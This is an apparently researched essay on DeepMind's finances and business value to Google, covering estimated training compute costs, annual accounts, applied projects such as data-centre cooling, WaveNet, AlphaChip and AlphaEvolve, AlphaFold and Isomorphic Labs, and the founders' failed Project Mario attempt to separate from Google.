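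In its first reported match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, but chess programmers complained that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind ran a fairer match of 1,000 games for the 2018 paper in *Science*, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that generated AlphaGo Zero's games, but the paper gives enough information to estimate it. The 4.9 million games took about three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. The paper doesn't state the average length of a game, but 200 moves is a reasonable assumption for Go.

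4,900,000 games × 200 moves = 980 million moves

980 million moves × 0.4 seconds = 392 million seconds (about 12 years)

392 million seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days ≈ 1,500 machines

AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs for the 100–0 match. If each self-play machine also had four TPUs, the training run used about 6,000 TPUs.

That is probably too many TPUs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first AlphaZero paper, gives the number used for self-play, which allows a check. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours at 0.2 seconds a move. The same calculation gives about 6,900 games in progress at once, and DeepMind ran them on 5,000 TPUs, less than one per game. AlphaZero's search ran at the same speed as AlphaGo Zero's, 4,000 simulations a second, so AlphaGo Zero's three-day run more likely used between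 1,000 and 1,500 TPUs.

Google began renting TPUs to the public in February 2018, at $6.50 an hour for a device with four second-generation chips. The 392 million seconds come to about 109,000 hours, so the run would have cost about $700,000 with four chips per game and under $200,000 with one. These estimates are rough, because the chips for rent in 2018 were newer than the ones DeepMind had probably used. DeepMind also ran 29 million games over 40 days with a network twice as deep. With four chips per game, that would have cost between $4 million and $8 million, depending on how much the deeper network slowed the search. Failed experiments and trial runs, which outsiders cannot count, may well have cost more than the finished runs.

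Even so, $8 million was about 2% of what DeepMind spent in 2017. An outsider would have had difficulty getting the chips. Google did not rent TPUs to others until 2018, and in 2017 its engineers reported that the first TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of the same period. If a TPU was 15 times faster, the three-day run would have needed roughly 15,000 to 22,500 GPUs, or 1,000 GPUs for about 45 to 68 days.

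Other groups soon achieved similar results in Go with ordinary hardware. Researchers at Facebook reproduced the method with about 2,000 GPUs in roughly two weeks, and their program beat leading professionals 20–0. David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, then improved the training procedure, and in 2019 Wu's program KataGo overtook Facebook's after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Both projects had DeepMind's published method to follow, and finding a method takes many more experiments than copying it. Still, it seems that DeepMind could have reached its Go results without Google, and that Google's computers brought them forward by a year or two.

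AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, needed even less computing power. DeepMind trained the 2020 version for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, the equivalent of perhaps 100 to 200 GPUs. The project depended much more on years of salaries for specialists who had no product to sell than on rare chips.

### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind's annual filings in Britain partly support this picture. In 2016, the year of the match against Lee, it spent £104.7 million on staff and related costs. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports a further fee of £41.1 million for services such as offices and computer systems, so buildings and machines together cost less than half as much as staff. Revenue was £40 million, all from other Alphabet companies.

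Costs then rose much faster than revenue. Business Insider reported a loss before tax of £281.9 million for 2017, more than twice the 2016 loss. In 2018 staff costs nearly doubled and the loss after tax reached £470.2 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. The 2019 loss was slightly larger, at £476.6 million. Staff and related costs that year were £468 million for about 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* noted that DeepMind attributed its rising expenses to technical infrastructure as well as staff.

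Google had covered these losses partly by lending DeepMind money. Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, reported that in 2019 Google waived repayment of £1.1 billion. This changed little because DeepMind's only income came from Alphabet, so Google could only have been repaid with money it had first paid to DeepMind. The "capital contribution" of £1,115 million on later balance sheets is almost certainly the same money.

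In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit.

| Year | Revenue (£m) | Expenses (£m) | Revenue as % of expenses | Profit or loss after tax (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 37 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 106 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 109 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 107 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 110 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 119 | 174 |

DeepMind's revenue tripled in 2020 while its expenses rose by only 9%. *DeepMind sees revenue jump and turns first ever profit* (2021) called the jump something of a mystery because the company didn't explain it. The most likely explanation is a change in how Alphabet paid DeepMind. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, the company charges other Alphabet companies a research fee equal to its expenses plus a margin.

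Under such a rule the owner's choice of fee determines the profit. Suppose a laboratory spends £1,000 million in a year. If its parent pays costs plus 8%, the laboratory reports a profit of £80 million. If the parent pays £400 million and lends the rest, it reports a loss of £600 million. Either way, the group has spent £1,000 million on the same research. Alphabet can't set the fee freely, because tax authorities expect companies in a group to charge one another roughly what unrelated companies would. Charging costs plus a margin is a standard way to satisfy them. But the rules allow a range of margins, and DeepMind's has varied from about 6% to 19%.

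So it doesn't follow from DeepMind's losses in the 2010s that the research was failing, or from its profits since 2020 that the research pays for itself. DeepMind depended on Google just as much when it was reporting losses as it did once it was profitable, although TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) argued that the new profit tied the laboratory inextricably to Google's products.

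Total expenses are a better guide to what Alphabet paid. In 2019 they were £717 million, or about $0.9 billion, while Alphabet's profit was $34 billion. Press reports have put DeepMind's revenue for the five years to 2024 at more than $7.8 billion, which agrees with the filings, and its operating spending at more than $9.6 billion. The difference of nearly $2 billion is probably not a true shortfall, because the two figures probably cover different periods. The filings show expenses of about £5.5 billion, or about $7 billion, for those five years, so the $9.6 billion most likely includes the early years after the sale.

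DeepMind's reported expenses have also become less informative. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows staff and related costs rising from £826 million to £1,012 million, while all other expenses fell from £564 million to £102 million. DeepMind attributes the fall to smaller charges from other Alphabet companies. Google DeepMind was training ever larger versions of Gemini at the time, so other parts of Alphabet must bear most of the computing cost. At the end of 2024, the London company's computer equipment had a book value of zero. DeepMind also paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). Each year's accounts rely on a written assurance that Google will support the company for at least another twelve months.

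### Could an independent DeepMind have raised the money?

OpenAI is the closest comparison, since it set out in December 2015 to do similar work as a non-profit. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In 2017 it spent around $30 million, while DeepMind spent more than $400 million.

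OpenAI, a laboratory outside Google, still did self-play research on a large scale. In 2018 it was training a program for the team video game Dota 2 with 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores rented from Google's cloud service. The program beat the world champions in April 2019, a few months before AlphaStar's best result. But by then OpenAI had decided that donations would not cover its plans. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and give staff a share in any profits, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion. In return, OpenAI agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud.

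The "global interest company" that DeepMind's founders wanted would have found it harder to fund the research. Without shareholders, it could not have sold shares to investors or given them to staff, whose pay was DeepMind's biggest cost. Technology companies were competing for the same few hundred researchers and paid them partly in stock. DeepMind would have needed to match those offers in cash or persuade people to accept less. Some would have accepted less, as early OpenAI recruits did, but DeepMind probably could not have hired a thousand people that way.

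Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion would have paid for about 13 months at DeepMind's 2019 rate of spending. Two funding plans came up in the separation talks, one for $5 billion and one for $15 billion. The smaller would have covered DeepMind's actual expenses from the start of 2019 until early 2023. An independent DeepMind would have had to be smaller. It might have skipped StarCraft, or the applied projects, and still produced AlphaZero and AlphaFold. That is a guess, but the computing figures make it plausible.

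By 2023 the money would have been much easier to find. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, raised $124 million in its first round and $13 billion in one round in September 2025. Both have raised more since. Investors will now fund even research that has no product. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in its first round in 2026, based on his record in reinforcement learning.

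Given these sums, Hassabis's present view that a rich parent was worth the loss of control is too strong as a general rule. It fits the years from 2014 to 2019 better, when no one else had offered a laboratory without products anything like £700 million a year. Much of the money for OpenAI and Anthropic came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also rented them computers. Even an independent DeepMind would probably have had a technology giant as its main supplier and largest investor. It would have kept more control than a subsidiary has, but less than the founders hoped for.

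### Sharing the chips with paying customers

Google owns its chips but has not had enough of them. heise online's *Alphabet's revenue continues growing and announces record investment in AI cloud* reports that Pichai planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 amount. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion in cash in 2025. Investing at the planned rate would use all or nearly all of the company's operating cash unless its income grows very quickly.

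Research is only one use of this equipment. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, managers justified the spending by citing the needs of Google DeepMind's models, search and advertising, and cloud customers. Pichai said in April 2026 that just over half of the year's investment in machine-learning computing would go to the cloud business. Some cloud customers are direct rivals of Google DeepMind. One of them, Anthropic, announced a deal in October 2025 for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars. Such sales help pay for Google's next chips and data centres, but they leave fewer chips for its own researchers in the meantime.

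This has changed what an experiment costs Google. When AlphaGo Zero played its games in 2017, nobody outside the company could rent a TPU, so lending DeepMind a thousand of them for three days lost Google no sales. A similar run today would use chips that Google could rent to customers or use for the next version of Gemini. That makes long runs of trial and error with uncertain results hard to justify, even when the science is promising. Competition for chips may also grow as AI takes over more of the research. According to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Google's models already speed up the development of their successors. If they can propose and run experiments faster than people can, the number of experiments will depend more on the supply of chips and less on the number of researchers.

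## What did Google's businesses get from DeepMind?

Before the 2023 merger, Google's businesses got lower costs and some product features from DeepMind, but no new line of business. A group called DeepMind for Google adapted the laboratory's research for the rest of the company. Several of the group's best-known results did not involve RL, and where RL was used, it usually saved a few per cent of a very large bill. Google has rarely put a money value on this work, so outsiders must estimate it from percentages.

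### Data-centre cooling

A data centre's computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers use more electricity to remove it. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described how DeepMind had reduced the electricity used for cooling. They trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict the building's efficiency under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the system from recommending settings that would break the operating limits.

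The 40% cut applied only to cooling energy. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Anything above 1 is overhead. Evans and Gao reported that the cut reduced this overhead by 15%. Google's average PUE was then about 1.12, or 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing. Taking 15% off the overhead saves 1.8 units out of 112, about 1.6% of the electricity. Google used roughly 6 terawatt-hours in 2016, so the same saving at every site would have come to about 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American industry, that is $7 million, about a twentieth of DeepMind's staff costs that year.

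The 40% also came from tests at a single live data centre. Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, so in 2018 DeepMind let the system control the cooling directly at several sites, reading the sensors and adjusting the equipment every five minutes. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* gives an average saving of about 30% after a few months, with the system confined to a narrow range of settings for safety. DeepMind does not seem to have published a later figure for Google's own sites. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described the 40% as a result across Google's global fleet, and reported the 15% cut in overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE itself. That is impossible, because it would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, and the ratio cannot go below 1.

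It is unclear whether Google's data-centre cooling systems count as RL. The 2016 system probably doesn't, since Evans and Gao did not mention RL and their networks learned to forecast from past data. The 2018 system probably does. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, wrote in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the core RL algorithm they used in two commercial buildings was similar to the one in Google's data centres. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the data centres out of its confirmed cases for lack of a public first-hand source.

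In those buildings, the reward was the negative of the energy used. Every five minutes the system read 50 measurements and sampled 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It threw out any that its networks predicted would break a comfort or safety limit, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it picked a less certain option to learn from it. Luo and colleagues alternated days between this system and the standard controller of Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The RL system used about 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic.

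The cooling test was careful, and it also shows why RL spread slowly outside games. A month in one building gave the system about 10,000 examples, because a chiller can only run in real time. AlphaGo Zero had generated nearly a billion moves in three days. Jim Gao, who had led the cooling work, left to co-found Phaidra, which sells this kind of control to other firms, so some of the outside income from the idea did not go to Google.

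### Speech and phone batteries

WaveNet, DeepMind's speech generator, had a more visible effect on Google's products and did not use RL. Older systems stitched together fragments of an actor's recordings. WaveNet learned from recorded speech to predict the sound wave one sample at a time, with thousands of samples for each second of audio. The research version was far too slow for a product. *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017) reported a version 1,000 times faster, which needed 50 milliseconds to produce a second of speech. Listeners rated its main American voice 4.347 out of 5, against 4.186 for the best earlier system and 4.667 for human speech, so WaveNet closed about a third of the gap between that system and human speech.

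According to Google DeepMind's *WaveNet* page, Google later used WaveNet and a lighter successor in Maps and Voice Search. Google also used them in a speech service that its cloud business sells. In 2018 it charged $16 per million characters for WaveNet voices and $4 for ordinary ones. This is one of the few cases where customers outside Alphabet paid a visible premium for DeepMind's research, although the money went to Google's cloud business.

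The Android work was also ordinary prediction. DeepMind (2018) described a neural network on the phone that predicts which apps the owner will open in the next few hours, so that Android can spend less power keeping the others up to date. DeepMind gave no figure for the power saved, but Google's Dave Burke said the feature had cut the number of times apps woke the processor by 30%, according to Android Authority's *Google tackles battery life, brightness with Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness*. This does not mean the battery lasts 30% longer, since the screen and the apps in use also consume power.

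### Video compression and faster code

RL's clearest success in a Google product was on YouTube. A video encoder gives every frame a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it. A low number keeps more detail and uses more data. The file has to stay near a target size, so data used on a quiet opening scene is not available for the action later. Choosing the numbers is therefore a planning problem, which suited MuZero.

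The reward was hard to define because a better picture usually needs a larger file, and the right balance differs from video to video. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, solved this by scoring each attempt against the program's own past results. They kept a running average of those results for each video and target size. If both the new attempt and the average stayed within the target, the program won by producing a better picture. Otherwise it won by exceeding the target by less. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, as in Go.

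On 3,062 five-second clips, this produced files 6.28% smaller on average than the standard encoder's at the same measured quality. The saving on real traffic was 4%, and DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) says that only a portion of YouTube's traffic used the system at the time. DeepMind did not explain the difference between the two savings. Real uploads vary more than five-second test clips, which may account for it. For a ten-minute video at 512 kilobits a second, 4% is about 1.5 megabytes out of 38, a saving that matters mainly to a company that stores and sends video on YouTube's scale.

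DeepMind also used AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero, to find faster ways to sort and look up data. The program built short routines from a processor's basic instructions, and its reward depended on whether they were correct and fast. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports a 70% gain in efficiency for sorting short lists, but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. DeepMind gave the routines to free software libraries, which saved computing time for both Google and its competitors.

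### The dispute over chip layout

Google often presents AlphaChip, an RL system for laying out computer chips, alongside these results, but it came from Google Brain and one of Google's chip teams, which published it in *Nature* in 2021. It became one of DeepMind's listed achievements when DeepMind merged with Google Brain. The system places a chip's large blocks, such as memory, on a grid one at a time, and a conventional method then arranges the small components. The system receives a higher reward for shorter wires and less crowded layouts.

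Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reported in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the one after that, plus 7 in a general-purpose processor. The Decoder reported that on the earliest of these TPUs, the wires in AlphaChip's blocks were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Shorter wires help a chip's speed and power use, but the 3.2% doesn't measure how much better the whole chip is.

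Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested a public version of the system and found that it did no better than older methods. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts worse layouts less and less often. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the critics had not first trained the program on other chips, which they called its main advantage. In one of their own tests, a program without this earlier training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in 6. They also objected that the critics had used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and chips made with older technology. *Nature* reviewed the complaints and upheld the paper in 2024, with an addendum.

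Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have since revised their 2023 study to address these objections, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added more modern test chips. Simulated annealing and human designers still beat AlphaChip, with much less computing.

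Both sides have something at stake, since Goldie and colleagues invented the system and Igor Markov, its most persistent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google's TPU designers had no reason to accept bad layouts for a multibillion-dollar chip, and Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win their trust. The designers' decision to use the layouts is therefore good evidence that the layouts were useful, but weaker evidence that RL was the best way to produce them. Google has not released the TPU designs on which it reports its best results, so outsiders cannot try simulated annealing on them.

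### AlphaEvolve

The largest saving Google has reported came from a system that is not an RL system. Google's data centres use software called Borg to assign jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processing power is idle, that power is wasted. Google DeepMind first tried AlphaZero on the problem and reported in 2023 that it cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19% in trials.

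AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a piece of code. An automatic test scores each new version, and the models start the next round from the best ones. This is trial and error with a score, but it is an evolutionary search because the scores select programs and do not train a network. For Borg, AlphaEvolve produced a few lines of code that rank the machines available for each job. By the announcement, Google had been running this code for more than a year, and it had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

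The two figures are closer than they look. If 5% of Google's hardware were idle in this way, a 19% cut would free just under 1% of the total. The researchers still preferred AlphaEvolve to deep RL for this job, because its solution performed better and because engineers can read and debug a short piece of code and predict what it will do. They can't do this with a neural network, which is a serious drawback in a system that every Google service depends on.

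If the same 0.7% applied to everything Alphabet planned to invest in 2026, it would be worth about $1.2 billion, nearly as much as the London company's total expenses in 2024. That is an upper estimate, since part of the investment pays for buildings and network equipment. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In December 2025, Google's cloud business began offering the system to selected customers.

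### Two attempts to earn money outside Google

DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led, was the more public of the two. It began in 2016 with Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard formula from the National Health Service (NHS), not AI. DeepMind offered it cheaply or free at first and hoped to be paid a share of hospitals' savings later.

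Researchers at University College London estimated in 2019 that Streams had cut the average cost of treating a patient with acute kidney injury at the Royal Free Hospital in London by about £2,000, before the cost of the app. They found no clear improvement in how well patients' kidneys recovered. If a hospital treated 2,000 such patients a year and gave DeepMind a tenth of the saving, DeepMind would have earned £400,000 a year. Its annual loss was in the hundreds of millions, so even success in every large British hospital would have covered only a small part of its costs. The work also brought a damaging dispute over patients' records and outside oversight. Google announced in 2018 that it would take over the Streams team, and in 2021 that it would close the app.

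The trading project had far more earning potential. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Hassabis in London to discuss applying AI to financial markets. Hassabis described DeepMind as "an Apollo programme", according to notes that one person read to reporters. That person felt the talk of markets afterwards sounded "grubby". The two sides planned a project called DeepTick, but DeepMind later decided to work alone.

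Accounts differ on why the trading project ended. According to Mallaby's biography, Google's wariness stopped it, while the former employees blamed Hassabis's lack of attention. Both may be true, since a project that worries the parent company needs a determined sponsor, and this one had none. The former employees also said that markets had proved hard even for AI and that the system beat the market only at times in simulations, so investors who consider the project a lost fortune are assuming it worked better than those employees described.

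### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold is the strongest case against judging DeepMind by revenue. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures, and RL played no significant part. DeepMind published predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and let anyone use them for free. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold every day. That is probably a slip, since Google DeepMind has elsewhere given about 3 million as the total number of users, which is still a lot for a scientific tool.

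Isomorphic Labs, a separate Alphabet company that Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs, handles the commercial side. In January 2024 it announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the drugs succeed. It had 17 drug programmes under way by early 2026. Hassabis said in 2025 that its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year, but in the Fortune interview he hoped to move towards trials by the end of 2026 if early tests on cancer drugs went well.

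A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development. Hassabis says that a drug takes about ten years to reach the market and that about one in ten succeeds. At those odds, 17 programmes would yield one or two drugs, some time in the 2030s. Isomorphic expects AI to improve the odds, but this has not yet been tested with any drug. Meanwhile, Alphabet has begun to share the science less freely. When DeepMind and Isomorphic released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, they limited it to non-commercial use, which kept its commercial value in drug discovery for Isomorphic.

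Hassabis told Fortune that commercial success allows Google to fund work like AlphaFold and give it away. By that reasoning, AlphaFold is a use of Google's profits and shouldn't be judged by what it earned. Google did gain prestige and an advantage in recruiting scientists, though nobody has measured either.

### What an advertising company wants

A small improvement in advertising is worth far more than any of these savings. Google's search auction ranks advertisements largely by multiplying the advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance of a click. An advertisement with a $2 bid and a 3% chance of a click is worth 6 cents each time it appears, while one with a $3 bid and a 1% chance is worth 3 cents. Google earns more when it predicts clicks more accurately. Search advertising brought in about $198 billion in 2024, so a 1% increase would have covered everything the London company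 spent that year and left several hundred million dollars.

DeepMind's known work in this area was modest. It helped improve recommendations in Google's app store. The RL system closest to Google's main source of income came from Google Brain, whose researchers applied RL to YouTube's recommendations in 2018. One of them, Minmin Chen, told a conference that the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views by nearly 1%. YouTube's advertising earned $15 billion in 2019, so a gain of that size might be worth $150 million a year, about 20 times the estimate above for cooling every data centre. Managers who wanted RL to earn money had reason to question DeepMind's work on StarCraft.

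After ChatGPT appeared, Google needed its laboratories to protect search, because a chatbot that answers a question directly can replace both the search and the advertisements beside it. Google built Gemini into search through AI Overviews, which are summaries above the results, and AI Mode, which works more like a conversation. Both could lead people to click less. In 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Business scholars call this an innovator's dilemma, in which an established company has to offer a new product that may damage its old one. Hassabis accepted the description in the Fortune interview and said, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

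Search has not suffered so far. Google's search revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 17% higher than a year earlier, and Google says that AI Overviews earn about as much from advertising as ordinary results do. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, messages to staff in 2026, Pichai and Hassabis put the Gemini app's audience at more than 950 million people a month. Hassabis called Google DeepMind the "AI engine room of Google". Gemini also brings in money from outside Google, since Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its own AI models on it, for about $1 billion a year according to press reports. This is a far larger return than anything DeepMind produced before the merger, but Google Brain's research and staff contributed at least as much to it as DeepMind's did, so it cannot all count as a return on the 2014 purchase.

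Whether advertisements belong inside the answers is less settled. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he was surprised that OpenAI had moved to advertising in ChatGPT so early. He did not object to advertising in general, but he questioned how it fits with an assistant, which people need to trust to act for them. Google's founders, Page and Brin, had a similar worry about search. In 1998, before they sold any advertisements, they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

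Google has treated its AI search features and the Gemini app differently on advertising. It began placing advertisements in AI Overviews in the United States in October 2024 and started testing them in AI Mode in 2025. The month Hassabis spoke at Davos, it also announced a trial that lets retailers offer discounts to people shopping in AI Mode. The Gemini app had no advertisements at that point, and Google said it had no plans for any. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because AI Mode and the Gemini app run on the same models and answer many of the same questions.

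## Project Mario: the attempt to separate from Google, 2015 to 2019

While Google's businesses were finding uses for DeepMind's research, the founders were trying to take the laboratory out of Google's control. The talks, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario, produced two term sheets (short, usually non-binding summaries of a deal), but neither became a contract.

Most of the detail comes from Mallaby, especially an excerpt from the biography, *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist*, published in the magazine *Colossus* in March 2026. Mallaby's main sources, Hassabis and Suleyman, were both on the losing side. *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (Dastin, 2025), a Reuters investigation, covers some of the same events and draws on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people.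 Parmy Olson reported the end of the talks in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. Of the three, only Mallaby gives the sums of money, the two term sheets and the roles of Google's Don Harrison and John Giannandrea.

### What the founders had already won

When news of the purchase broke, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had promised the founders an ethics board. Hal Hodson gave a fuller account in March 2019 in *1843*, The Economist's magazine. According to his source, a person familiar with the transaction, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. 9to5Google summarised two terms of the agreement: Google could not unilaterally take control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built,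 "whenever it may be created". Futurism took this to mean that AGI might stay with Hassabis's team rather than become another Google technology.

If Hodson's source was right, the founders left the 2014 negotiations with an agreement that a court might enforce, which the usual lists of the sale's conditions leave out. But its main protection applied to AGI, which did not exist. Nobody would have called AlphaGo or the WaveNet speech generator AGI, so the clause gave the founders no say over how Google used them. Neither company has published the contract, and Google could have argued that almost any later system fell short of the definition. Some of Hodson's sources doubted that DeepMind would ever build AGI. The founders needed a new agreement because they wanted control of the laboratory while it was still working towards AGI.

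### An Alphabet company with a 3-3-3 board

After the reorganisation of 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to move from Google to Alphabet. According to Mallaby, Harrison, the executive in charge of Google's acquisitions, proposed making DeepMind an Alphabet company with a 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders.

Each side would have needed the votes of two of the three outsiders for a majority on the nine-member board. If the board had the usual powers, Alphabet would have been paying for a laboratory that it could not give orders to. Hassabis had asked for the same standing as Waymo, but this arrangement would have given DeepMind much more independence, because Alphabet kept control of Waymo when the car project became a separate company in December 2016. Olson reported, citing one person who had seen a shortlist, that Barack Obama was among the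 people DeepMind wanted to approach for an independent review board.

Google's own dealmaker proposed this in 2015, when few people at Google expected AGI soon and the seats would have made little difference to the company that year. The offer also came at a good time to keep DeepMind's researchers happy, since OpenAI was about to start hiring for similar work as a non-profit. Former employees told Dastin that some people who left DeepMind for OpenAI thought a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI. The founders' own first attempt at outside oversight, the safety board meeting at SpaceX, had come to nothing. According to Mallaby, Page favoured the new arrangement, and by 2016 the two sides had a term sheet.

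Pichai then objected that AI was core to Google. In a public letter that April, he had written that computing would move from "mobile first" to "AI first". AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a month earlier. The founders' research success was therefore making it harder for them to win a separation, because each result that raised DeepMind's reputation gave Google more to lose by letting it go.

Three of Dastin's sources described an earlier and flatter refusal, saying that after the 2015 reorganisation Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, told Hassabis that a spin-off was out of the question. The AlphaGo match can't have improved relations with Porat's finance department. One person familiar with the finances told Dastin that Hassabis had promised $1 million to the winner without getting Google's approval, and that the finance staff had to scramble to send the money. The sum was trivial for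 Google, but the episode did not help the case for giving DeepMind control of a much larger budget.

### The plan to walk away

With the term sheet stalled, the founders prepared to leave without Google's consent. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside and set up the new laboratory as a company limited by guarantee, an English legal form that many charities, clubs and professional bodies use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. Nobody can take it over by buying shares, and its rules can require it to spend any surplus on its stated purpose.

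DeepMind's founders wanted it to become a "global interest company", a term that has no meaning in English law. Becoming a company limited by guarantee would have given the idea a legal form. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which quotes Olson's report, describes the founders' aim more loosely, as a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use.

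The form also made fundraising hard, since a company limited by guarantee can raise money only through loans, contracts or donations. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, roughly a third of his fortune, which came largely from Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016. That left $4 billion of the $5 billion target to find, close to what the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was then giving away in a year.

Axios, citing Mallaby's book, reports that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, pushing Google to let DeepMind go. The plan may have been most useful as a threat, because a credible way out would have given Google a reason to reopen the term sheet. If so, the founders only needed Pichai to believe that they could get the $5 billion.

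### What the law allowed

Google owned every share in the London company, so the founders could not take it with them if they left. They and their researchers would have had to resign and start again elsewhere, while their existing employment contracts limited what they could do next.

Under English law, employees may plan to compete with their employer while still in the job, but they may not recruit colleagues for the new venture or take the employer's secrets to it. This made it difficult even to prepare a mass departure, because the founders would have had to sound out the people they meant to take.

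Two further restrictions applied after they left. A non-compete term bars someone from working for a rival for a set period, and a non-solicitation term bars them from recruiting former colleagues. English courts refuse to enforce either if it goes further than the employer's legitimate interests require, and they rarely uphold a non-compete longer than a year for ordinary employees. They allow longer terms against people who have sold a business, because the buyer has paid partly for the seller's promise not to compete. Google could cite the price of about $650 million to justify such terms. In California, where Google has its headquarters, employees can generally ignore non-competes, so a researcher at Google Brain could join a rival more easily than one in London.

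Courts can also stop a team from leaving together. In 2008, after dozens of UBS employees had moved to Vestra, a new wealth-management firm, the High Court in London barred Vestra from soliciting more of the Swiss bank's clients and staff. DeepMind's founders would have been attempting a similar move with several hundred people, against an owner with far more money for lawyers.

The laboratory's inventions would also have stayed with the company. Under the Patents Act of 1977, an employer owns the inventions its employees make in the course of their normal duties, and much the same rule applies to copyright in computer code. If Hodson's source described the 2014 agreement correctly, it limited what Google could do with DeepMind's technology, but a veto over use would not have let the founders take the code with them.

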